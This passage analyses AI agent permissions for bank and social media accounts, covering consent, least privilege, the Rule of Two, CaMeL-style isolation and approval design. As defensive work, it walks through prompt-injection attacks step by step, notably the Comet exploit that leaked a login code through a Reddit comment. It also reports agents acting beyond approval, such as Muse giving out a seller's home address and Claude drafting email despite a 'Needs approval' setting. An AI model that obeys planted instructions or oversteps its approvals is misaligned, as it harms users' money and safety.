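Unlike a bank account, which mostly holds information about its owner, a social media account also holds what other people have shared with the owner, including posts that only those people's friends can see. An owner who lets an agent read all this is consenting on behalf of people who may not know that the agent exists.

The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, few of whom had agreed to share it. It worked like this:

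1. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" that people used with their Facebook accounts.
2. About 270,000 people installed it and agreed to share their data.
3. At the time, Facebook also let a program collect information about the friends of a consenting user, such as their location and the pages they liked, unless the friends' privacy settings prevented it.
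4. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which broke Facebook's rules.

In April 2018, Facebook estimated that a quiz app's data on up to 87 million people had been shared with Cambridge Analytica, or about 320 people for each person who installed the app. Cambridge Analytica said it had received data on no more than 30 million. Even on the lower figure, more than 99 percent of those affected had never installed the app.

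The permission let Kogan collect the data without breaking into anything, and only a rule prohibited him from passing it on. In April 2014, Facebook had announced that programs would lose access to friends' data unless the friends used the program too, and it gave existing programs a year to adapt. The change ended this kind of collection well before the case became a scandal in March 2018, but it couldn't recover the data already copied. Facebook then cut off programs that a user hadn't opened for three months and stopped programs from posting to personal profiles. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy practices.

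According to Instagram's developer documentation, a permission now gives a program access only to data created by the user who granted it, with a few exceptions for public information. According to Meta's *Comment Moderation*, a program has also needed the comment permission since August 2024 to see the usernames of people who comment on a professional account.

An agent that answers comments has to read what other people wrote, but it does not need the commenters' profiles or the user's private conversations with them. X forbids developers to infer or store sensitive facts about its users, such as their health or political beliefs. A language model might infer an illness from a comment while writing a sympathetic reply, and X would have no way of knowing. As in 2014, the platform relies on developers to follow such a rule once the data has left its systems. One agent reads far less than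 Kogan's quiz collected, but a company that runs agents for millions of people could accumulate a similar collection of data.

### Muse's automatic connection

Meta makes the agent Muse and also owns Instagram, Facebook and Threads. Outside programs have to ask for access to Instagram, but Muse gets access to all three platforms automatically if the user signs up with a Meta account in the same Accounts Center as her accounts there. Someone who installs Muse to chase a refund may therefore give it access to her social media accounts without deciding to. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default of no access.

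According to Meta, Muse can use whatever the user can already see in these apps, for example to turn a recipe video she saved into a shopping list. This includes posts that her friends share with only a small group, which Instagram's rules don't allow outside developers' programs to read. Meta thus appears to give its own agent a kind of access that it stopped giving other companies' programs after learning how they could misuse it.

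In Meta's defence, it already stores these posts, so no new company receives a post when Muse reads it. Muse by itself doesn't move data out of Facebook, as Kogan's quiz did. Meta also says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems or use interactions containing private messages to improve its AI. It does use other interactions for this unless the user turns the setting off. For people who don't use Muse, Meta promises not to link information from external sources, such as a connected calendar, to any Meta account. That promise doesn't cover a friend's Facebook post, which is already linked to the friend's account.

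The remaining danger is that Muse puts information from these accounts in an email or on a website because it misunderstood a task or followed a planted instruction. Sentinel, the program that checks Muse's outgoing actions, is supposed to prevent this. Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but doesn't mention answering a comment. Users must approve every purchase, but they can let Muse do other tasks without asking.

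A user who wants to use Muse only for her bills can sign up with a new account instead of her existing Meta account, or check the Accounts Center to see which accounts are connected. Either takes a few minutes, but she has to know about the connection first. Meta could solve this by asking for her permission when Muse first needs to read Instagram for a task.

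## When one agent holds both accounts

Narrow permissions can add up to a broad one when a user connects both her bank and social media accounts to the same agent. Suppose the agent can read her bank transactions but can't move money, and can read and answer the comments under one post but can't see her private messages. If the agent were hijacked, it could learn her salary from the transactions and publish it in a reply. It couldn't do this with either permission alone, because the bank permission doesn't let it publish anything and the social media permission doesn't let it read anything secret.

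In Miller's terms, the agent's authority has grown by more than its permissions. If E(P) is the set of effects that an agent can cause with permissions P, then

E(bank ∪ social) ⊋ E(bank) ∪ E(social)

which means that the set on the left contains everything on the right and more. The published salary is one of the extra effects. A user who grants the two permissions on separate consent screens, perhaps weeks apart, could easily miss it.

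### From a comment to the bank account

The danger is greatest when strangers can write text that the agent reads. An attack on the user's two errands could go like this:

1. A stranger comments on her latest post, and the comment contains an instruction for any AI agent that reads it.
2. The agent reads the comment with its social media permission, as it must in order to answer comments.
3. It mistakes the instruction for part of its task.
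4. It carries out the instruction with another permission. With a payment permission, it might send the stranger money. With access to her email, it might forward him a password-reset message.

The stranger never contacts the bank, which receives a permitted request from the user's own agent, as in the confused deputy problem.

An attacker can therefore use a low-stakes account to reach a high-stakes one. Reading a feed is low-stakes only if the agent can't do anything dangerous in response to what it reads. Social media makes the attack easy because anyone can comment on a public post. Reaching the agent through a bank account is harder, but someone who knows the account number can send one cent with an instruction in the payment reference. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) treats other people's transactions as untrusted for this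 reason.

The number of paths from incoming text to an action grows quickly as the user connects more accounts. Suppose one agent reads comments, private messages and emails, and can publish replies, send emails and make payments. Any of the three kinds of text could trigger any of the three actions, which makes nine paths. With a separate agent for each account, the social media agent has two paths, the email agent has one, and a bank agent that reads only the balance and saved payees has none, so the total falls to three.

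### The Comet case

In 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave demonstrated an attack of this kind on Comet, a rival browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a user who opened a Reddit page and clicked a button to summarize it. One of the comments contained a hidden instruction. Without any further action from the user, Comet did the following:

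1. It looked up her email address in her Perplexity account.
2. It had Perplexity email her a one-time login code.
3. It read the code in Gmail, where she was already logged in.
4. It posted the address and the code in a reply on Reddit.

The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account. Comet could act on every site where she was logged in, which could have included her bank, although the demonstration didn't involve one.

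Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, which prevents a program on one website from reading the user's data on another, so a program on a Reddit page can't open the user's Gmail. The policy didn't help here because the agent opened Gmail just as the user would.

Brave reported the problem on July 25, 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By August 13 the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then tested Comet again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. That was more than a year ago, and Comet may well have improved since. Brave had a commercial interest in exposing a competitor's flaw, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, by one of the Brave researchers, later disclosures showed that the case wasn't isolated,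 and OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep page text separate from the user's instructions, check each proposed action against her request, ask her before taking sensitive actions, and isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. Least privilege would have stopped this attack at its first step because summarizing a Reddit page requires access to only that page.

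### One-time codes and reset links

Email is especially dangerous to combine with other accounts, because many services send login codes and password-reset links to it. An agent that can read the user's inbox therefore has some control over most of her other accounts. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Simon Willison, 2025) describes an attacker who emails the user's assistant, claims to have her permission, and asks it to forward her password-reset emails and then delete them.

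Meta says Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox. If Comet had done the same, Brave's attack would have failed at the third step. This applies least privilege to data, since an agent rarely needs a reset link to pay a bill or answer comments.

Using software to remove login codes from an email before the model reads it is safer than telling the model to ignore them, because an attacker may be able to override that instruction but can't extract codes the model never received. The software can still miss a code in an unusual format, or a login link that contains no obvious code. A small drawback of either method is that the user has to enter the code herself when a login requires one.

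### Willison's condition and the Rule of Two

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and has a way to send data out. Even loading an image from the web can send data out, because the agent can put stolen data in the image's address. A link can also carry data out when the user clicks it.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely because he distrusts products that claim to detect injections. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

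Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's condition. It says that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a new session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. It needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check. Parkinson and colleagues' example rule forbids the same combination outright.

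Meta's rule covers more than Willison's condition, which concerns only stolen data. A payment to the wrong company may reveal nothing, but it does change something. The two rules give these results for the user's errands:

| What the agent does | A | B | C | Willison's condition | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the bill with details the user typed | No | Yes | Yes | Allows it | Allows it |
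| Finds the bill by email and can pay only the electricity company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows it if the agent has no other way to send data | Requires approval |
| Finds the bill by email and can pay anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbids it, since a payment reference can carry data | Requires approval |
| Answers comments on one public post, with no private data | Yes | No | Yes | Allows it | Allows it |
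| Answers comments and can read private messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbids it | Requires approval |
| Reads comments and the bank balance, then reports to the user | Yes | Yes | No | Allows it | Allows it |
| Does both errands in one session with full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbids it | Requires approval |

An action that the rules allow can still be unsafe. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with properties A and C can do harm even without private data. The agent that answers public comments has both properties. Meta also acknowledges that its rule doesn't address excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes, so an agent could follow the rule and still pay the right bill twice.

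Meta allows an agent to switch properties during a session if the switch doesn't complete the path from untrusted text to harm. For example, the agent could read the comments and then access the bank balance if software had permanently disabled its ability to reply, pay or send anything. The session keeps property A even after the agent closes the comments page, as it does under Parkinson and colleagues' rule.

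### Separate agents and sessions

The most direct way to satisfy both rules is to use a separate agent for each account. Besides its own token, each agent needs its own browser profile, so that it doesn't share the other's logins, and its own conversation history and memory. If the agents shared a memory, the social media agent could save a planted instruction that the bank agent later reads when it pays the bill. The case studies by Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack involving ChatGPT's long-term memory.

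Users would probably prefer to talk to one assistant that passes jobs to the others, but this can reopen the path between accounts. Kim and colleagues tested their own version of IsolateGPT, an earlier design in which a planner assigns work to an isolated agent for each application. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 72 percent of tasks, compared with 81 percent without a defence. These figures include attacks with false information as well as planted instructions. Isolation didn't stop an injection from causing harm within the application where the agent read it, and an isolated agent could return text that misled the planner. The researchers were promoting a competing design, but both weaknesses follow from how IsolateGPT works.

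### Limits on which sites a task can combine

If the user wants to keep a single agent, its browser can restrict which sites it opens in the same session. Let W be the sites where strangers can write and S the sites with sensitive data or functions. If H is the set of sites the agent has opened in the session, a simple rule is

H ∩ W = ∅ or H ∩ S = ∅

so the agent can open sites from one group but not both. The order doesn't matter. An agent that reads the bank account first still has the data in its input when it later comes across a malicious comment.

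This rule would have stopped the Comet attack between Reddit and the Perplexity account. But the user's email belongs to both groups, because strangers can write to her and her inbox contains private messages. The agent therefore couldn't open her email in any session. To let the agent find the electricity bill, the browser's maker would need to add an exception, such as a separate program that passes on only the amount due.

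A narrower policy can also limit what the agent does on each site. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one entry in a project's issue tracker. The ideal policy lets the agent open that entry and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. A follow-up task, such as paying a bill after answering comments, is harder to handle because it needs new permissions. Clearing the agent's input is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If the input stays, software has to determine the new permissions while a stranger's text is still in it.

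Limits on the agent are easiest to enforce if software checks web requests instead of clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that does this using information from each site's developers. The software should then recognize a payment request whichever button the agent presses. Without that information, the software has to interpret the page. *Prismata* (2026) points out that pages mix the site's structure with untrusted text such as product reviews.

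### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets an agent combine accounts but tracks which data strangers could have influenced. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on his own proposal to use two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program for carrying it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. For the electricity bill, the program might look like this:

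```
bill = find_email("electricity bill")
amount = quarantined_model("How much is due?", bill, type=Money)
payee = saved_payee("Electricity Company")
make_payment(payee, amount)
```

The privileged model writes the program before anything reads the email, so an instruction in the email can't add a step. It can still change a value the program uses, and if the program has branches, it can influence which one runs. In Willison's original design, if the program took the payee's account number from the email, an attacker could have substituted their own.

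To prevent this, CaMeL tags each value with its sources and who may see it, then checks the tags before each tool call, much as Microsoft's policy engine checks labels. Here the amount came from an email, so the policy might allow the payment only up to 120. If the payee had come from the email too, the policy could require the user's approval. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the two models protect against changes to the agent's sequence of actions, and the tags protect against misuse of data.

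Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo, and the agent completed a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 112 professional tasks that required several agents. Without any data policies, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A likely reason is that the privileged model has to plan how to use each tool's output before seeing it. The results don't contradict each other, because the setting differed from the earlier tests.

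Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1 to 0.5 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

All the remaining successful attacks used text that one agent passed to another. In a separate demonstration with three agents, each running CaMeL, a user asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

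The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. No attacks succeeded against it. On the professional tasks, it lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Separate agents for the bank and social media accounts need a similar barrier if they exchange anything.

Kim and colleagues' Prompt Flow Integrity divides the work between a trusted and an untrusted agent, each with its own access token. The untrusted agent reads strangers' text and has little or no access to anything else. The trusted agent receives only a label such as `#DATA0` in place of the text. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, it can choose its next action after each step. The system warns the user when untrusted data is about to enter a sensitive tool call or the final answer, and it requires her approval before the trusted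 agent can follow untrusted text as an instruction.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the system reduced the share of tasks completed from 81.4 to 61.9 percent. The share completed without any attack succeeding rose from 12.4 to 61.9 percent. No attacks succeeded, but Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the user received a warning, and a real user might click through it. The system issued 1.49 warnings per task, compared with 4.11 if it had asked about every tool call. It also took 63 percent longer and cost 88 percent more to run. Most of the additional failures occurred because the models misused the labels or asked the untrusted agent the wrong questions. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

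Researchers are adapting these ideas to agents that use a screen or browser. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a model writes the whole plan, including its alternatives, before anything reads the screen. *SPIDES* (2026) proposes information-flow controls for browser agents.

### Paying a friend who asked

One objection to separating accounts is that many useful tasks need more than one. Suppose a friend sends the user a private message asking for the money she owes him for dinner, and she tells her agent to pay him. The task involves someone else's text, her bank account and a payment, so the Rule of Two would require approval if one agent did it all in one session.

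Meta's rule may offer a way around this, because an email agent doesn't count as processing untrustworthy inputs if it reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. That seems too lenient for payments, since a thief who hijacks Tom's account can write to her as Tom.

The task needs information from both accounts, but no agent needs permission to use both:

1. The social media agent reads the message and fills in a form with a name and an amount. It has no access to the bank.
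2. Ordinary software checks that the name matches one of the user's saved payees and that the amount is no more than 100.
3. The user sees "Pay Tom 30" and confirms.
4. A payment program sends the money to the account number saved at her bank.

A name from a fixed list and a number can't carry an instruction to the payment program. If a thief has taken over Tom's account, he can at most cause a payment of 100 to the real Tom, or to another of the user's saved payees if she doesn't notice the wrong name. CaMeL could do much the same in a single program, taking the amount from the message and the account number from the bank.

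The user has to confirm the payment once, which many people would want to do anyway. She has more to do if Tom isn't a saved payee or says he has changed banks. A thief would write the same thing, so she should call Tom before adding the new account.

The objection is stronger when the task is less definite. If she asks the agent to settle up with everyone from a group trip, it has to work out who paid for what from a long conversation. It can produce a list of names and amounts, but she has to check the whole list because any message might have distorted it. If Tom asks her to buy festival tickets by following the steps on a website, the agent can't reduce the task to a name and an amount. She has to buy the tickets herself or let someone else's text direct an agent that can spend her money.

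## Asking for approval and ending permissions

When the user confirms "Pay Tom 30", she gives an approval, a yes to one particular action before the agent performs it. Connecting the agent to her bank is a different decision, because there she consents to a permission that covers actions nobody has proposed yet. Let P be the set of actions that the agent's permissions cover, and Q the part of P that the agent may do without asking. An action *a* goes ahead only if

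*a* ∈ P and (*a* ∈ Q or she approves *a*)

When a user gives consent, she sets which actions the agent is permitted to take. Narrow permissions protect her even when she isn't paying attention, but she has to choose them before she knows what the agent will propose. Approving individual actions lets her judge the actual payee or wording, so she can catch a mistake that her permissions allow, such as a second payment of the same bill. Approval only helps if she reads and understands the request. If her permissions include unrestricted transfers, one careless approval can cost her 12,000.

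Users don't always realize that choosing "always allow" enlarges Q. Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes how Matt Robb let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace and granted "always allow" permissions when he connected it. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, messaged him "Yep, I'm here!". Robb had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting offers or sharing the address, so he thought he was enlarging only P. Meta says each approval covers only what the user approved, but this gives users little protection when one approval covers a whole marketplace account.

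### What people agree to

Researchers studied how people grant permissions long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and a user who disliked the list could only cancel the installation. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. About 17 percent of each group paid attention to the permissions, and only 3 percent of the online respondents answered all three questions about their meaning correctly. According to Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, 42 percent of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed.

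Since 2015, Android apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions while they are running, usually when they first need them. In 2020, Google added a one-time option and began removing permissions from apps that people hadn't opened for months. Asking at the moment of use suits an app that needs only a few permissions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may need many pieces of data for a single request. Asking for each one could interrupt the user constantly.

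Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data with tools such as a banking app or a calendar, choosing to always share, share once, refuse once or never share. In five of the 20 decisions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. The researchers warned participants about this and first asked them questions about privacy to make them more careful.

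Even so, 95.1 percent of participants chose "always share" at least once. About 97 percent shared unnecessary data at least once, and 90 percent did so in at least 15.4 percent of the requests they saw. Participants chose "always share" in 22.2 percent of decisions about finance and 55.6 percent of those about entertainment. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* mistakenly presents these two figures as shares of people.

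The rate of "always share" was nearly the same for the banking tool (24.8 percent) and Instagram (26.2 percent), so the gap between finance and entertainment doesn't mean that people are careful with banks and careless with social media. These were decisions about sharing data in invented situations, so they are weak evidence of how people would approve a real payment or post.

Participants shared unnecessary data about 38 percent of the time when they recognized that the task didn't require it, compared with about 78 percent when they thought it did. If a prompt reads only "Share your transaction history?", the user has to work out whether paying a bill requires it.

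### Approving one action after another

At first, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but had to ask before writing to them, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93 percent of the prompts. Anthropic says that within weeks users developed approval fatigue, paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

If 93 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93 percent of them, so that approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers other evidence of the problem. It examines 290 user reports about agents that work with files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect.

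Anthropic then added a sandbox, in which Claude Code could change files in its working folder without asking but had no network access by default. This cut the number of permission prompts by 84 percent, because limiting what the agent could do made many of the questions unnecessary.

How far this carries over to bank and social media accounts depends on the task. Anthropic doubts that its approach to approval would work for people who can't read commands, but most people can judge a payment of 84.20 to their electricity company. Fatigue should also be a smaller problem for bills, because a household pays only a few a month, while some programmers face hundreds of prompts in a session. Answering 20 comments a day is more like programming, with many similar requests that are nearly all harmless.

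A bank account has no exact equivalent of the sandbox, because a payment has to leave the account to be useful. The closest match is permission to pay one known company or, for social media comments, a tool that can only save drafts. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise programming, but interrupting the agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already sent.

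To find out whether approval stops harmful actions, researchers need to know which requests are harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which looks fine, but it has filled the file with the full invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens:

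| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values in the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated the consequence in words, for example that the file about to go to the auditor was built from raw invoice rows. It had the best results, but its advantage over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Adding information had a clearer benefit, since the share of harmful requests approved fell from 55.0 to 32.5 percent.

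Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests in a short session where they had nothing else to do. A real user is trying to get her own work done, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how hard it is to do that while judging the accuracy and safety of an agent's steps. She will also see far fewer harmful requests than the volunteers did, so she may be less alert when one comes. None of the scenarios involved a bank or a social network, so the exact percentages don't transfer to either.

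### What the screen should show

An approval screen should contain whatever the user needs to notice the likely mistakes. For the two errands, that means:

| Detail | Electricity bill | Reply to a comment | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount or exact text | 84.20 | The whole reply, including any link | A misread bill, an insult or a leaked secret |
| Recipient | Company name, account number and whether she has paid that account before | The comment, its author and who can read the reply | A forged bill or the wrong thread |
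| Account used | Her current account | The profile that will publish | Money from savings or a post from her work profile |
| Her own request | "Pay my electricity bill" | "Answer the comments on my latest post" | An agent that is doing more than she asked |
| Source of the details | An email that arrived today | The comment | A possible planted instruction |
| Whether she can undo it | Only if the company refunds her | She can delete it, but copies may remain | How carefully she should check |

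When the user is asked to approve the bill payment, the most important detail to show is whether the account number is new. Few people remember their electricity company's account number, so they are unlikely to notice a wrong one if they see only the number. A warning such as "You have paid this company nine times, but never to this account" is much harder to miss. When asked to approve a reply, the user needs to see the full text because a summary such as "thanks Anna for her comment" could hide a planted link.

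The last row is based on *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. The study recommends showing users whether they can recover from an action, and using stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

Software other than the model should fill in these details from the actual tool call. If a hijacked agent writes its own approval request, it can describe a payment to a thief as "your monthly electricity bill". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind warning about harmless-looking summaries that exploit people's trust in automation and attacks that wear reviewers down with requests. The approval should apply only to the values shown on the screen, as the dynamic linking rule requires for European payments.

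A clearer screen can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment in which a new display of an agent's work helped participants find errors faster, but those who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each stated consequence to the recorded events behind it, so that the user can check it. In a real product, their monitor would have to produce these statements. It detected 89.2 percent of the violations in a separate test, so a user who relied on it completely would miss the rest.

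### When to ask

Asking about every action seems safest, but it may not be if the user gets tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of reviewers' attention, without testing people. A simple calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose that in one week an agent makes two payments and takes 48 minor actions, and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A wrong payment costs 100 and a wrong minor action costs 1. If the software asks only about the payments, the user catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, and the expected loss is

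2 × 0.01 × 100 × 0.2 + 48 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.88

If it asks about all 50 actions and she catches only 30 percent of the mistakes, the expected loss is

(2 × 0.01 × 100 + 48 × 0.01 × 1) × 0.7 ≈ 1.74

Asking 25 times as often roughly doubles her expected loss. With these invented numbers, asking about everything is better only if she still catches more than about 65 percent of the mistakes. Nobody has measured how quickly a bank customer's attention declines, so the right number of prompts is uncertain, but it is probably well below the maximum.

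A developer could instead have the agent ask for approval only for payments above a certain amount. This rule is easy to understand and suits payments to a known company, but like a spending cap, it also needs a monthly total. Social media has no good equivalent, because how embarrassing a reply is can't be measured as a number.

Another option is to ask about anything new, such as a payee the user has never paid, a person she has never messaged or a changed account number. This targets the actions that thieves need most, and few of the prompts would concern routine payments. The software has to judge what is new from a record that the agent can't edit, such as the payees saved at the bank. It also shouldn't treat one approval as a reason to trust a payee with any amount. A combined rule for payments might be:

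```
ask if payee_account is not saved at the bank
    or amount > 120
    or paid_this_month + amount > 120
    or this bill number has already been paid
```

Current products often ask too much or too little. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. But its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, didn't let them set any permissions and opened Gmail without asking. Claude created an email draft without asking even under its "Needs approval" setting, apparently because it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but the setting is misleading because a user who chooses it will reasonably expect to be asked.

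Muse needs approval for every purchase, and users can't change this rule. They can let Muse do other tasks without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. They can also switch from the default to "always ask", as Engadget suggests. Meta's executives told Axios that they don't want Muse to ask about every small action because people would start approving requests without thinking.

Requiring approval for purchases is sensible because most people buy things rarely enough to keep reading the prompts. But the rule leaves unclear whether paying an existing electricity bill counts as a purchase. It also wouldn't have helped Robb, since he was selling. Requiring the agent to ask before giving his home address to anyone new would have interrupted him once per buyer and prevented the stranger from coming to his home.

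### How permissions grow

An agent's permissions tend to accumulate because users have a reason to add one whenever a task fails but rarely have a reason to remove one. If a user grants *r* permissions a month and each lasts *d* months, the agent will have about *r* × *d* permissions at a time. For example, if the user grants two a month and each lasts half a month, the agent will have about one at a time. If none of them ever ends, it will have 48 after two years.

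A connector may request too much access on the first day, bundling permission to read, send and delete email when the task only requires finding a bill. Permissions also accumulate later, because a Model Context Protocol client requests its old scopes along with the new ones.

Scheduled tasks need standing permissions, which stay in force even after the user no longer needs the task. An agent that checks a user's email for electricity bills every morning while she sleeps can't wait for her to grant access each time. But after she changes supplier, the agent may keep reading her email every morning to look for the old supplier's bills.

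A permission can expand without a new request. Anthropic notes that a tool hosted on someone else's server can change at any time after the user approves it. If a bill-finding tool gains a function for forwarding messages, the user's earlier consent may cover that too. A harness can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the tool's description and asking again when it changes, although this wouldn't reveal a change in behaviour that the description doesn't mention.

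Some researchers want software to learn permissions from past choices. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted their participants' decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. This could save users many prompts, but a model that predicts people's choices accurately also reproduces their mistakes, and nearly all the participants had shared data unnecessarily. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A system that treats them as a sign of trust could grant a standing permission because a tired user kept clicking "approve".

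### How to end them

The simplest remedy is to end a permission when its task is done. This works well when the bank can tell that the task is complete, as with a single payment. It is harder for a task such as "answer the comments", because comments may arrive for months. That permission can reasonably end after a fixed period, such as a week after the post.

Permissions for ongoing tasks need a renewal date. The US open-banking rule that never took effect would have required companies to ask customers to reauthorize access after a year. A renewal request is one more prompt that people may approve without reading, so the permission should end if the user doesn't respond. The request should also show how the agent used its access. "This agent read your transactions 340 times and made 11 payments" helps the user decide whether to renew more than "Continue?" does.

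Between renewals, the service can remove unused permissions, as Android does and as Facebook did after three months. The software has to count the user's tasks as use, not the agent's requests, because otherwise a daily check that the user has abandoned would keep its permission indefinitely. A short inactivity limit would remove permissions needed for yearly tasks, such as preparing a tax return, but granting access again takes only a minute.

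The user should also be able to revoke one permission without breaking the others. Claude Cowork gets a separate token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. But when Michael and Roesner tested the product, they couldn't use the app to withdraw its permission to access a folder, and an old session still had that permission when they reopened it. Only six of the 21 research designs they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

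When a user disconnects her bank in the agent's app, the app may delete only its own copy of the token. If a thief already has another copy, it will work until the bank cancels it, so it is safest to revoke access at the bank as well. Revoking access doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" such data. The user should therefore also delete the agent's memory and history, as far as the product allows.

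All of this is easier with a log that an ordinary person can read. Meta says Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, along with every permission the user has approved. An entry for the electricity bill might look like this:

```
December 3, 09:12
Paid 84.20 to Electricity Company, account ending 4711
For: "Pay my electricity bill every month"
Approved by: you, at 09:11
Permission ends: November 30
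```

The log's "Approved by" line should show whether the user approved that one payment or gave a standing permission, since the difference could matter in a dispute. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it. If the user's bank requires evidence that she withdrew an agent's authority, as Wells Fargo's new terms do, the log should also record when she withdrew it.

### The electricity bill every month

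Suppose the user replaces her single errand with a standing one: "Pay my electricity bill every month." The bank lets the agent pay only the company's saved account, once for each bill number and up to 200 a month, until November 30 next year. This is P for payments. Within it, the agent's software may pay up to 120 a month without asking, which is Q. A separate permission lets the agent read only messages that the company sends. The year might go like this:

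| Month | What arrives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| December | A bill for 84.20 | The agent asks, because this is the first payment |
| January | A bill for 96.50 | The agent pays and notifies her |
| February | A bill for 131.00 after a cold month | The agent asks, and her yes doesn't raise the limit for March |
| March | A bill for 84.20 with a new account number | The bank refuses the payment, and the agent tells her why |
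| April | A reminder for a bill she has already paid | The bank refuses a second payment |
| May | A bill for 842.00 | The bank refuses it, because it exceeds 200 |

In March, a tired user might have approved the forged bill, but her approval wouldn't have been enough because the new account was outside P. If the company really has changed banks, she can call the number on an old bill and then add the new account to P herself. The agent shouldn't be able to add it for her, however convincing the email is.

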